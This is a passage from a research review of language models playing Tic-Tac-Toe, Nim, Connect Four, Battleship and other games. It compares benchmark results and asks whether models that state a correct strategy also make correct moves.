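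| GLM-5.2 | 92 | 98 | 91 | 9 / 0 | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95 | 96 | 96 | 4 / 0 | 98.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96 | 98 | 99 | 1 / 0 | 99.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93 | 100 | 100 | 0 / 0 | 100% |

The last column covers only positions in which at least one legal move was a mistake, so it excludes the first move of the game, where every square draws. Minimax exploits every mistake, so even a small error rate can lose many games. GPT-5 nano made mistakes on 12% of the scored moves and lost or forfeited 24% of its games, which is consistent with about two scored moves per game.

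Wins against the random opponent show almost none of this, because a random opponent rarely exploits a mistake. GPT-5 nano won 89 games and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which never lost to any opponent, won 93, a difference well within chance. If a model playing O fails to block a threat created by X's second mark, five squares are empty and a random X completes the line one time in five. If the model plays X and misses the same kind of threat from O, four squares are empty and a random O completes the line one time in four. Minimax completes it every time. A high win rate against random play therefore shows that a model can complete its own lines, but very little about whether it blocks its opponent's.

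GPT-OSS did worse against the tree search, the weaker of the two serious opponents, than against minimax. It drew 68 games with the tree search and 80 with minimax, and 23 of its games against the tree search ended in an illegal or unreadable move. Rada and Lisý suggest that the tree search's occasional errors lead to unusual positions that rarely appeared in the model's training.

Time to reason makes a large difference. The researchers ran two of the models against minimax at three effort settings, and measured the working by the number of tokens the model wrote per move:

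| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, optimal moves | 73.1% | 84.3% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5 nano, tokens per move | 1,055 | 3,527 | 7,248 |
| GPT-5 mini, optimal moves | 75.8% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, tokens per move | 351 | 763 | 1,899 |

The same model thus makes more than twice as many mistakes when it writes less before moving. Many of its low-effort errors can't be due to missing knowledge of the game, unless writing more lets it work out something it didn't know.

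The effort setting may also explain why another benchmark found much worse play. In *BotzoneBench*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) had models each play 32 games against an optimal Tic-Tac-Toe program, with the legal moves listed in every prompt. Gemini 3 Pro Preview drew all 32, Qwen3-235B-Instruct drew 31, Claude Sonnet 4.5 drew 19, DeepSeek-3.2 drew 16, and GPT-5.2 drew 15. The smallest model, Qwen3-7B, drew 3. The five larger models had all passed the first level, which requires winning at least half of the decided games against a random player.

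Li and colleagues used each model's default settings. GPT-5.2 drew about 47% of its games, as would a player who gets each of two decisive moves right 69% of the time. That 69% is not far from GPT-5 mini's accuracy at low effort. The gap between GPT-5.2 here and GPT-5.4 in the other study may therefore come more from the amount of reasoning than from the newer version, although the prompts and opponents also differ. With 32 games, a draw rate near 50% also has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

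Li and colleagues prefer fixed opponents because a ranking of models against one another depends on which models took part. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) had run a tournament with this problem a few months earlier, in *Who is a Better Player*. They had 20 models play each other once per round-robin and repeated the round-robin three times. Each turn, a model gave its move, a short analysis and its "emotion", chosen from a list running from desperate to excited.

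Gemini 1.5 Flash ranked first in Tic-Tac-Toe, with 15 wins and 4 losses on average. Two models trained to reason did worse. DeepSeek-R1 won 8 and lost 8, and o4-mini won 5 and lost 13. Only about 7% of the games were drawn. Two players who make no mistakes always draw, so at least one player made a mistake in nearly every game, but the standings don't show how frequent or serious the mistakes were.

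The tournament also produced long loops, in which A beats B, B beats C and so on until some model beats A. The longest loop in Tic-Tac-Toe contained 19 of the 20 models. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that each model has its own strengths against particular opponents, but chance is enough to explain it. If all 20 models were equally good and each game were a coin flip, a loop through all of them would be almost certain. Each pair also met only once per round, so one of the two had the advantage of moving first.

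### Tic-Tac-Toe in disguise

Tic-Tac-Toe has few positions, and a great deal of published text discusses them, so a model could pick a good move because the board looks familiar, without working out the consequences. Describing the same game in different notation helps to check for this. Every good move has an exact counterpart in the new notation, so a model should play as well as before if it works out the consequences, and worse if it depends on familiar-looking boards.

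Rada and Lisý wrote four such disguises. The mildest replaces X and O with B and W and leaves out the name of the game. In the second, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is Tic-Tac-Toe, as one can see by arranging the numbers in a magic square, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15:

```
2 7 6
9 5 1
4 3 8
```

An opponent who holds 2 and 7 threatens to take 6, so the player can find the blocking number by subtraction: 15 − 2 − 7 = 6. The third version adds 5 to every number and makes the target 30. The fourth turns the game into a story about crossing a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps. The table gives the share of optimal moves against minimax, with 100 games per version.

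| Model | Ordinary grid | Renamed marks | Sum to 15 | Sum to 30 | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 87.1% | 88.8% | 78.5% | 84.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 88.7% | 90.1% | 77.9% | 83.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 95.6% | 100% | 98.6% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 95.0% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 70.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7% | 98.2% | 100% | 93.7% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 97.1% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.1% |

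The other three models played every disguised version at least as well as the grid. Rada and Lisý conclude that performance is largely the same however the game is described. That is fair for the strongest models, but it understates the effect on Qwen and Flash Lite, whose error rate rose from about 5% to almost 30% in the river story. The disguised versions also took more tokens. GPT-5.4 wrote about 810 per move on the grid and 3,590 in the river story.

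Every model did at least as well at "sum to 15" as on the grid, which the researchers attribute to the fame of the magic square. The arithmetic may help too, since a model that can subtract doesn't have to spot lines on a board. Four models scored higher at "sum to 30" than on the grid, even though "sum to 30" is not a famous puzzle. But the river story needs the same sums as "sum to 15", so arithmetic can't be the whole explanation.

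The researchers also counted how often summaries of the reasoning traces named Tic-Tac-Toe. Only 26% of Flash Lite's summaries for "sum to 30" did, yet the model played 99.1% of its moves correctly, so it probably was not just recalling boards from memory. The count is a minimum, because a model may recognise the game without naming it and can then rely on memory. Changing the board size is a stricter test because it can also change the correct moves, as it does in Connect Four.

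The same models did better at Nim, which supports the idea that they find calculation easier than reading a board. This version starts with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7 stones. Players take turns removing any number of stones from one pile, and whoever takes the last stone loses. Perfect play follows a short rule. With the pile sizes written in binary, a player should leave a position in which every column contains an even number of ones. If only piles of one stone would remain, the player should instead leave an odd number of them. The starting piles are 001, 011, 101 and 111, which already have an even number of ones in each column, so the second player can force a win.

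A player can therefore win at most 50 of 100 games against minimax, the ones in which it moves second. Six of the nine models won all 50, and the other three won 49, 47 and 44. GLM-5.2 never gave up a winning position in those games, although it lost nine games of Tic-Tac-Toe that it could have drawn.

### Does a model improve by keeping notes on its games?

Rada and Lisý then tried to improve GPT-5 nano's Tic-Tac-Toe at medium effort without retraining it. After each game, the model noted whether each of its moves was sound and whether it had affected the result. An earlier type of memory would have marked every move in a lost game as bad, even if most were good. After every 20 games, the model condensed its notes into about 20 general rules. From then on, its prompt contained those rules and eight of its own moves from similar positions.

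The researchers ran five rounds of 20 practice games, each followed by 50 test games against minimax, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. With a simple memory that recorded only positions, moves and results, the model drew 81.8% of its final test games. Move-by-move reviews raised the average to 82.6%, and adding the written rules raised it to 86.8%. The model had drawn 76 out of 100 games at high effort without any memory. It did better with the simple memory, but it was also using a new procedure in which it plans and solves a move in several steps, so the improvement can't be attributed to the memory alone.

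Adding the rules produced a modest gain of four points (one-sided p = 0.039). The gain bears directly on stated strategy because the model wrote the rules itself, in general terms that did not refer to particular positions. With the rules, it also wrote fewer tokens per move than it did without memory.

### The language of the prompt

A model's play can also depend on the language in which it receives the game. In *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had three small models each play against a copy of itself, with the two copies reading the game in different languages, such as German and English. The board symbols and numbered squares were identical. Each pair of languages was used for 400 games in each order, and a player who made an invalid move got a chance to correct it before losing the game.

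The researchers scored each language by its margin, meaning wins minus losses as a share of all games, averaged over the other seven languages. In Tic-Tac-Toe, the margins of the best and worst languages differed by 0.47 for Gemma 4, 0.36 for Ministral 3 and 0.32 for Qwen3. In Arabic and Hebrew, the models lost more often to columns and diagonals than to rows, and in the game records they mistook other sets of squares for lines.

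Gemma's margin was +0.25 in English and −0.22 in German. When Cheng and colleagues kept the game in German but had Gemma reason in English, its margin rose to +0.20, closing 89% of the gap. Reasoning in Spanish closed only 17%. So most of the loss came from reasoning in German, not from reading the game in German. All three models are small, with three to four billion parameters, and larger ones may vary less between languages. Still, a tester who asks for advice in English and then runs the games in German could mistake an effect of language for a difference between a model's advice and its play.

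### Connect Four

There is less evidence for Connect Four. Rada and Lisý had their three strongest models play ten games against a random opponent and ten against a tree search limited to 5,000 simulations, again switching sides halfway.

| Model | Wins against random | Model's moves per game | Wins against tree search | Model's moves per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10 of 10 | 4.9 | 0 of 10 | 10.9 |
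| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 of 10 | 5.4 | 0 of 10 | 13.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 10 of 10 | 5.9 | 0 of 10 | 6.2 |

The models beat the random player almost as fast as the rules allow, since a win takes at least four discs. But none of them won a game against the tree search, which also makes mistakes, so results against the random player alone would overstate their skill. Each model played only ten games against the tree search, and the 95% interval for its true win rate runs up to 28%, but 30 games without a win across three models are hard to explain by bad luck. The same models play Tic-Tac-Toe almost perfectly, so their skill in the smaller game does not carry over to the larger one.

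A perfectly played game takes 41 discs, about 20 per side, but the models placed only 10.3 on average before the game ended. Rada and Lisý infer that the models start making mistakes in the opening. But a game's length doesn't show when the losing mistake was made. A model that lost after ten moves may have made it on its second move, or may have missed a simple block on its last. Scoring each move with a solver would show when the mistakes occur.

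*Surgical Post-Training* (2026) describes a test that could help answer this question. It generates Connect Four positions, writes each one as text, for instance as a list of coordinates, and asks the model for all the winning moves. A perfect solver then checks the answers. There are so many possible positions that a newly generated one is unlikely to have appeared in any training text, so the model is unlikely to be answering from memory. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reports a much larger tournament, with 27 models and 1,404 games, but its version of four-in-a-row lets players put a piece on any free square instead of dropping it down a column, so its results can't stand in for results on Connect Four.

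### Battleship

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a cooperative version of Battleship. The board is 8 by 8 and hides four ships, each two to five squares long. One player, the Captain, may take up to 40 shots and ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions, which a partner who sees the whole board answers. Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs. Each model then played 54 games as Captain on the same 18 boards, with GPT-5 always answering the questions.

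The main score, called F1, combines the share of shots that hit (precision) with the share of ship squares found (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Captain | F1 | Shots | Ship squares found | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shots | 0.317 | 40.0 | 67% | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.367 | 30.4 | 63% | 14.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 36.6 | 86% | 14.1 |
| Most likely square | 0.614 | 28.8 | 99% | 0 |
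| People | 0.615 | 28.3 | 97% | 8.2 |
| GPT-5 | 0.716 | 22.8 | 100% | 8.0 |

GPT-5 needed five or six fewer shots than people did and asked about as many questions. GPT-4o and Llama used nearly all their questions and still did much worse than a program that asked none and fired at the square most likely to contain a ship. Llama fired fewer shots than GPT-4o but failed to hit over a third of the ship squares, so shot counts alone would be misleading here.

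To find out what the weaker models lacked, Grand and colleagues replaced parts of the models' play with calculation. A program sampled many ship layouts that fitted the hits and misses so far and gave each one a weight. After every answer, it multiplied the weights of the layouts that agreed with the answer by 0.9 and the weights of the others by 0.1, to allow for mistaken answers. For example, if layouts with a ship in the top row hold 40% of the total weight and the answer to "Is there a ship in the top row?" is yes, their share rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or 86%.

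The program could then choose the shot, by picking the square that a ship covers in the greatest weighted share of layouts. It could also choose the question, by taking several suggestions from the model and keeping the one whose answer should reveal most, which is usually one with a near-even chance of yes and no. The F1 scores were:

| Model | Model chooses both | Program chooses questions | Program chooses shots | Program chooses both |
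|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.367 | 0.393 | 0.685 | 0.741 |
| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 0.471 | 0.727 | 0.753 |
| GPT-5 | 0.716 | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.722 |

Better questions barely helped the two weaker models, but better shots took them past the human average, so their main problem was turning what they had learned into a good shot. The prompt for each shot already gave them the rule the program uses, which is to choose the hidden square most likely to contain part of a ship. GPT-5 gained nothing from the program, so its own shots were about as good as the calculated ones. The calculated shots aren't necessarily optimal, as the 5 by 5 example showed. Grand and colleagues did not run GPT-5 without questions, so its score doesn't measure how well it would play the ordinary game.

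The weaker models may struggle partly because they have trouble reading the grid. When GPT-4o played the partner, who can see every ship, and answered without reasoning first, it got 68% of people's yes-or-no questions right. Guessing would get about half right, while people got 92.5% and GPT-5 got 92.4%. GPT-4o's score rose to 81% when it was asked to reason step by step, and to 88% when it wrote a short program to work out the answer.

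## Does stating the right strategy go with making the right move?

Grand and colleagues gave their Battleship players the rule for choosing a shot, and the weaker models still chose bad shots. To find out whether models that come up with good advice themselves also play well, researchers have to measure both the advice and the play in the same model. They have tried this in several studies, using quite different definitions of "knowing" and "doing".

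### Right answers in one conversation, wrong moves in another

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on six computer games and described a "knowing-doing" gap. Its examples come from NetHack, a dungeon game. Models often left the dungeon soon after the start, which ends the game. When the researchers asked in a separate conversation what happens to a player who leaves from the first level, the models answered correctly. Models also kept dying from eating rotten food, which they could say was dangerous, and from overeating, which the prompt warned against.

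Here, "knowing" meant answering a question about the game correctly, and "doing" meant the moves in the game record. The models played very poorly overall. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, got about 1.5% of the way through NetHack on average.

The examples show that the mismatch happens, but not how often. Missing information could also explain some of them. In NetHack, a dead monster becomes dangerous to eat as it ages, and the models were given only their 16 most recent observations. A model could correctly state that rotten food kills but still eat it because the observations that showed the food's age were no longer in its input. Leaving the dungeon is harder to explain that way, because the player had hardly moved when it happened.

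Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, measured how often a similar mismatch occurs. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, psychology and game theory. One of the game-theory concepts was strict dominance, where one strategy gives a higher payoff than another whatever the other players do. A model that defined a concept correctly then had to judge whether an example fitted it, produce an example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it fitted or stopped fitting.

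The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. On the judging task, they got a little over a quarter of the answers wrong, where guessing would get half wrong (a failure score of 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1). These rates pool the three subjects, and producing an example of a dominant strategy is quite different from playing a game.

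Mancoridis and colleagues named the pattern after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. They argue that a correct definition is good evidence that a person understands a concept, because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways and a good exam question reveals those. If models misunderstand it in other ways, they may still answer the same question correctly.

They also had models produce an example and then judge it in a new query. The judgment contradicted the example about a third of the time for GPT-4o, less than 2% of the time for o3-mini and about 2% for DeepSeek-R1. A consistent misunderstanding therefore can't explain all of GPT-4o's mistakes. DeepSeek-R1, though consistent, still failed 39% of the production tasks and 52% of the editing tasks after defining the concept correctly.

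### Tic-Tac-Toe with the winning lines written out

In *Testing spatial reasoning of Large Language Models*, Liga and Pasetto (2023) looked for a correlation between knowledge and results in Tic-Tac-Toe. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude-2 played second against a minimax program. After every move by either side, the model had to list the lines on which each player could still win. The prompt gave all the winning lines at the start, so the model only needed to cross off each player's blocked lines.

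The study measured knowing by the accuracy of these lists, using the same F1 score that Grand and colleagues used for Battleship. It measured doing by the result of the game and the number of turns it lasted. Each model played four games on the ordinary board and four on a 5 by 5 board, where a player needs five in a row. The four games on each board differed in how the researchers announced their moves, from a neutral sentence to a threat to erase the model if it didn't win.

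Liga and Pasetto reasoned that if the models used their lists, better lists should go with longer games or draws. They detected no such correlation. These are the averages from their game-by-game results, counting only the model's lists of its own lines:

| Model | Accuracy of lists, 3 by 3 | Turns, 3 by 3 | Accuracy of lists, 5 by 5 | Turns, 5 by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.53 | 4.5 | 0.54 | 16.0 |
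| GPT-4 | 0.54 | 6.3 | 0.59 | 15.8 |
| Claude-2 | 0.72 | 6.5 | 0.67 | 10.5 |

On the ordinary board, the models ranked in the same order on both measures. On the larger board, the model with the best lists had by far the shortest games.

Across the twelve individual games on the ordinary board, the correlation between accuracy and game length is 0.09. With so few games, the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, so a fairly strong connection is still possible. On the larger board the correlation is −0.79, more likely because longer games lower the accuracy score than because knowing more made the models play worse. As a game goes on, more lines close, and a model that forgets to cross them off its list makes more errors.

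The lists also don't show which line a player must block first. Suppose X holds squares 1 and 2, O holds the centre, and it is O's turn. X can still win on four lines: 1-2-3, 1-4-7, 3-6-9 and 7-8-9. Only the first needs a block now, but a model could list all four correctly and then mark square 7 without contradicting anything it had written. The lists measure whether a model can follow the state of the board, which is part of playing well, but not whether it knows a strategy.

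A finer test would compare individual moves to see whether a model blocks more often when its list includes the threatened line. Liga and Pasetto graded the lists move by move, so their records could support this test, but they compared the lists' accuracy only with the length and result of whole games.

### Naming a strategy and applying it

In *Scaffolding the Strategist*, Singh (2026) scored the two abilities separately in the same answers. The questions use Harold Hotelling's model of competition, in which sellers choose a location and a price, and each customer buys wherever the price plus the cost of travel is lowest. In one question, a café owner knows only the café's own location, price and share of customers over six days. The language model has to work out the rival's location and price, then choose the café's next move.

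GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, which is trained to reason, each answered three inference questions of this kind in three wordings, with three repetitions, for 27 answers per model. GPT-5.2 judged whether each answer identified the right principle and, separately, whether it applied the principle correctly. Without extra instructions, GPT-4.1-mini identified the right principle in 8 answers (29.6%) and applied it correctly in none. GPT-5-mini identified it in 10 (37.0%) and applied it correctly in 5 (18.5%).

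Singh also reports a "gap" of 29.6% for GPT-5-mini, or 8 answers. That is more than the difference between 10 and 5, so it presumably counts the answers that named the principle and then failed to apply it. The rest of the table follows:

| GPT-5-mini, no extra instructions | Applied correctly | Not applied correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the right principle | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Did not name it | 3 | 14 | 17 |
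| Total | 5 | 22 | 27 |

GPT-5-mini applied the right principle in 20% of the answers that named it and in 18% of those that didn't. Eight answers both named and applied the principle, about the number expected if naming and applying were unrelated. Three others applied it correctly without stating it correctly.

Singh then tried four kinds of extra instruction. One told the model to state general principles first, derive predictions from them, and only then conclude. With this instruction, GPT-5-mini named the principle in 7 answers and applied it in 7, and Singh concludes that the gap had closed. But these were not all the same answers. Singh's table still gives a gap of 14.8%, or 4 answers, so only 3 answers both named the principle and applied it.

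Across all five sets of instructions, GPT-5-mini applied the principle in 8 of the 36 answers that named it (22%) and in 12 of the 99 that didn't (12%). The difference is in the expected direction but too small to rule out chance. An easy question can also make the model more likely both to name the principle and to apply it, even if naming it doesn't help the model apply it.

To test what the model does, this study has it work out a rival's position in a written answer, and no opponent replies. The measure is therefore closer to the production tasks of Mancoridis and colleagues than to a game.

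### Agents that write their own advice

*Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) compared people with four agents over many games of Connect Four, Othello on a 6 by 6 board, and a containment game named CircleCat. Each agent is a program that has a language model play repeatedly and save lessons from each game for the next. The researchers took the strategy notes an agent had saved before a game as what it knew. They describe notes from selected games but don't score them. To assess play, they compared the moves with the choices of a solver or another evaluation program.

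In CircleCat, the player puts a wall on one cell per turn, and a cat then moves one step to a neighbouring cell. The player wins by trapping the cat and loses if it reaches the edge of the board. Before its 50th game, one agent's notes recommended closing gateways that several of the cat's shortest escape routes share, instead of just walling off cells near the cat. Writing cells as (row, column), with row 0 as the top edge, the end of that game went like this:

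1. At step 7 the cat was at (2,5). The agent observed that row 1 was only one move away and that the edge came next.
2. At step 9 the cat was at (1,4). The agent put a wall on the edge cell (0,4).
3. By step 11 the cat had moved to (0,5), which was also on the edge, and the game was lost.

At step 9 the cat could reach both (0,4) and (0,5), and the agent could close only one. To help, the advice about shared gateways had to change a move at step 7 or earlier. After the loss, the agent made its notes about a tenth longer. In the next game the cat reached (1,6), which had two open edge cells beside it. The agent walled one, acknowledged that the other was still open, and lost the same way.

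The Othello example is less clear. In Othello, a player who has no legal move must pass, so good players try to keep moves available. Another agent described a late position correctly, saying that the key question was which move would let it keep playing after the opponent's best reply. It then had to pass twice and lost 11 discs to 25. It had lost the previous game 12 to 24 in much the same way. Guo and colleagues treat this as a failure to act on a sound idea. But every available move may already have led to a pass, in which case the agent didn't go against its own advice at that point. So few squares were left that a program could have checked this by searching every continuation.

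In Connect Four, an agent with even longer notes said that a disc in one column would complete a vertical four. It made the move, but the game continued and the agent lost. Taking an immediate win is the right rule, so the agent's mistake was misreading the board.

Over many games, the people improved more steadily than the agents. All 12 Connect Four players raised the share of their moves that matched the solver's best choice, while the agents' gains were inconsistent. The two groups' win rates differed little. No agent won any of its last ten counted games at any of the three, and the median person won 10% at Connect Four, none at Othello and 20% at CircleCat. The researchers recorded people's moves but not what they would have advised, so the study can't show whether people follow their own advice any better than the agents do.

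An agent that has to discover the rules can also go wrong by trusting its own statement too soon. *Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) studied a Qwen model in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. It examined 50 selected plays in which the model got stuck on a level. In all 50, the model had stated a rule about how the game worked. The model tested the rule before relying on it in 11 plays, tested part of it in 25 and didn't test it in 14. A test meant acting or checking the game record because of a prediction, then comparing the result with that prediction.

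Those counts are rough. Other AI models did the reading, and for the 32 plays that were read twice, the first reading found a test in 8 and the second found a test in 21. The sample also contains only failures, so it can't show whether the model tested its rules more often when it succeeded.

In one play, a bar on the screen shrank as the player moved, and the model had printed 17 measurements of it. Eight fit a rule that each move removed four cells, and three contradicted it. The model still built this rule into a route planner and planned 45 actions, expecting to finish with eight cells left. The game ended at action 22. The model acted on its stated rule, but the rule didn't fit the evidence, so in the audit of a hundred decisions this would count as bad advice that the model followed.

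A model can check its rules more often and still play worse. Aioanei and colleagues trained a model on examples of rule-checking. Among its replies that defined a rule, the share that checked the rule against the record rose from 18% to 82%, but the number of levels it completed on 30 games it hadn't trained on fell from 141 to 55. The trained model's typical reply was also more than three times as long, and both versions had the same time limit, so the trained model may have had less time to play.

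### Does better advice go with better play?

These studies offer little evidence on whether models that are better at stating a strategy are also better at applying it. In the Potemkin study, nearly all the definitions were correct, so their accuracy can't distinguish models that use concepts well from those that don't. Liga and Pasetto tested three models, which ranked in the same order for knowledge and play on one board but not on the other. In Singh's study, GPT-5-mini did better than GPT-4.1-mini at both naming and applying strategies, but it is also newer, so greater general ability could explain both results.

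None of these studies scores both advice and play and compares them across games. Paglieri and colleagues tested six games but report knowledge questions only for NetHack, and Guo and colleagues did not score the agents' notes. The evidence is indirect: GPT-3.5 already gave sensible general advice for Connect Four, while far stronger models that play Tic-Tac-Toe almost perfectly failed to win a game of Connect Four against a tree search. So a model may give equally sensible advice for both games but play one very well and the other poorly.

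The GPT-5-mini answers are the closest available evidence to a comparison across positions within a single model, and they show at most a weak connection between stating the right strategy and making the right move. Schmied and colleagues measured something related in bandit problems, where a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Research on poker has separated the steps between knowledge and action.

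Chance also produces mismatches. Suppose a model gives the right advice 90% of the time and, independently, finds the right move 70% of the time. It will then give the right advice but make the wrong move in 27% of cases (0.9 × 0.3). A rate like that shows that moves are harder than advice for this model, but it doesn't show that the model had identified the right move when it made the wrong one.

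Single failures are even weaker evidence. Aioanei and colleagues restored the game and the model's conversation to an earlier point in each of four failed plays, then let the model continue ten times from each point. Without any help, it completed the level in 19 of the 40 continuations. An agent that lost to the cat once might likewise have won from the same position on another try.

The studies give good evidence that language models often state the right strategy but apply it poorly. They give almost no support for ranking players by the quality of their advice, but they don't show that such a ranking would fail either, because hardly anyone has scored the advice finely enough to test it.

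### Was the advice knowledge in the first place?

Some of these cases may involve no gap between knowing and doing, because the model never knew how to play. "Keep your moves available" and "close shared gateways" don't specify a move, so a tester applying the standard of rule conformity would have to leave out most of the positions in which the agents supposedly broke these principles. On this reading, the CircleCat agent had learned some phrases that good players use but could do little with them in play. Guo and colleagues come close to this view when they conclude that the agents pick up the vocabulary of strategy more readily than the procedures for applying it.

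Mancoridis and colleagues consider a similar objection to their own test, that a correct definition may be too little to count as understanding. A teacher, for example, might not believe that a student understands the quadratic formula until the student has used it a few times. They therefore reran the analysis, requiring several correct judgements of examples as well as a correct definition. The models that passed did only modestly better on further examples, so a few correct uses didn't guarantee much either.

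The ARC-AGI-3 experiments also suggest that general advice is of limited use to a model. At points where an earlier play had gone wrong, the researchers sampled 16 replies under each of several conditions and counted how many took the same next step as a successful play. In one game, 7 or 8 of the 16 did so without help, 3 did when the prompt included five sentences of advice to check the evidence, and 15 did when it included the specific fact missed in the earlier play. The model could act on that fact when given it, but advice to check the evidence didn't lead the model to find it.

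But vagueness can't explain every case. "Leaving from the first level ends the game" rules out a particular action, and "block" specifies a single square whenever the opponent has one open threat. A defender of the opposing reading can still argue that the model knew the rule but didn't recognise that it applied to the particular staircase or row.

A tester could check this by showing the model the exact position and asking which action is fatal or which square blocks the opponent. If the model answers wrongly, it had a correct rule but couldn't apply it to the board. If it repeatedly answers correctly and still plays something else from the same position, neither vague advice nor a misread board explains the move. The question Paglieri and colleagues describe was about the first level in general, so the answer can't show which of these two cases applies.

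Mancoridis and colleagues give an example of the second kind from outside games. GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, recognised that its own word didn't rhyme. The equivalent in Tic-Tac-Toe would be a model that leaves a row open and, when shown the same board again, points to the square it should have taken.

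## Where between stating a rule and making a move do models go wrong?

A model that misses a block may have misread the board, or it may have seen the threat and then written down the wrong square. The game record looks the same either way. Dividing a move into steps lets a tester check each one separately. In this position from the first section, it is O's turn:

```
X X .
. O .
. X O
```

1. Read the position: X holds 1, 2 and 8, and O holds 5 and 9.
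2. Recall the rule: win if possible, otherwise block.
3. Apply the rule: O has no line to complete and X threatens 3, so O must take 3.
4. Announce the decision: "I will take square 3."
5. Output the move: give 3 in the format that the game program accepts.

Testers divide the process into these steps, but a language model doesn't have to follow them in order. A model that answers without reasoning may write only the last step, the move. Mistakes also carry into later steps, so a model that misreads the board can apply the right rule correctly and still lose.

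### Reading the position

A program can check directly whether a model keeps track of the board. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk did this for 35 games, including Connect Four, in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026). They gave four models the formal rules of each game and asked for the position after a given move, all the legal moves, or the position after five given moves from the start of the game. The table shows how often the answers were exactly right.

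| Task | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-OSS 120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, next position | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Connect Four, legal moves | 0% | 75% | 95% | 100% |
| Connect Four, after five moves | 95% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| All games, next position | 31.3% | 80.6% | 83.6% | 95.6% |
| All games, legal moves | 14.1% | 71.1% | 69.1% | 83.9% |
| All games, after five moves | 13.3% | 38.9% | 59.1% | 73.4% |

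Gemini 2.5 Pro made no mistakes in Connect Four, yet its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, won none of its ten games against a tree search, as an earlier section described. Misreading the board is therefore unlikely to explain those results, although Świechowski and colleagues wrote positions as lists of formal facts, which may be easier to read than a drawn grid.

Most models were worse at listing the legal moves than at updating the position. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro's lists overlapped with the correct ones by 78% on average (moves on both lists, divided by moves on either), but only 15% of them were exactly right. A player needs only one legal move, so an incomplete list matters only if it leaves out the best move or the strategy depends on counting moves. The Othello advice in the previous section, "Keep your moves available", depends on counting. Guo and colleagues observe that the agent used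 the word "mobility" correctly but did not consistently tie it to the number of legal moves it would have later. In one version of Othello, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed the legal moves exactly in only 45% of positions and GPT-OSS in 85%, so even a model that tried to follow the advice might miscount.

Llama's Connect Four results show how hard it can be to interpret a failure. In tests on the same games, it gave the exact position 95% of the time after five moves but never after four. A model that could not track the board through four moves would be unlikely to give the correct position after five. The way Llama wrote its answers probably explains part of its low score.

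Stronger models make fewer simple reading errors. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) examined models' chess commentary. Open-weight models often put pieces on the wrong squares or suggested illegal moves. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly avoided such errors, but the lines of play they described became inconsistent after several moves.

Where models go wrong also depends on the notation. *LEAD* (2026) separated choosing a move from updating the position afterwards in two puzzles. In Checkers Jumping, where two sets of identical pieces swap places, OpenAI's o4-mini mostly made mistakes in updating the position. In the Tower of Hanoi, where a player moves disks between pegs, it mostly chose the wrong move. Each disk has its own number, which makes the position easier to update.

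Cluttered scenes from modern board games are much harder to read. *LLMs as Rules Oracles* (Peper, Gandra and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called LudoBench. Its 638 questions, in three tiers, are about pictures of five such games, which the researchers set up in a program called Tabletop Simulator. The examples below come from Kingdomino, in which players build a kingdom out of tiles.

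| Tier | Example | Nine models, average | Hobbyist players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | How many crowns are pictured? | 63% | 96.7% |
| Rules | How many points does the kingdom score? | 36% | 89.1% |
| Short-range optimisation | Which new tile will add the most points? | 8% | 82.2% |

The models' averages include tests without a rulebook, while the people always had one. This disadvantages the models but cannot explain most of the gap, since even the models that gained most from a text rulebook improved by only about seven percentage points overall. The tiers also use different questions, so the drop from 63% to 36% does not measure how often a model misuses a rule after reading the picture correctly.

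### Recalling the rule

For 30 of the rules questions, all about the complex game Pax Renaissance, Peper and colleagues checked separately whether GPT-4o had found the relevant rule and whether its answer was correct.

| Rulebook | Found the rule | Found it and answered correctly | Missed it but answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Text | 22 | 14 | 2 |
| Images of the pages | 27 | 15 | 0 |

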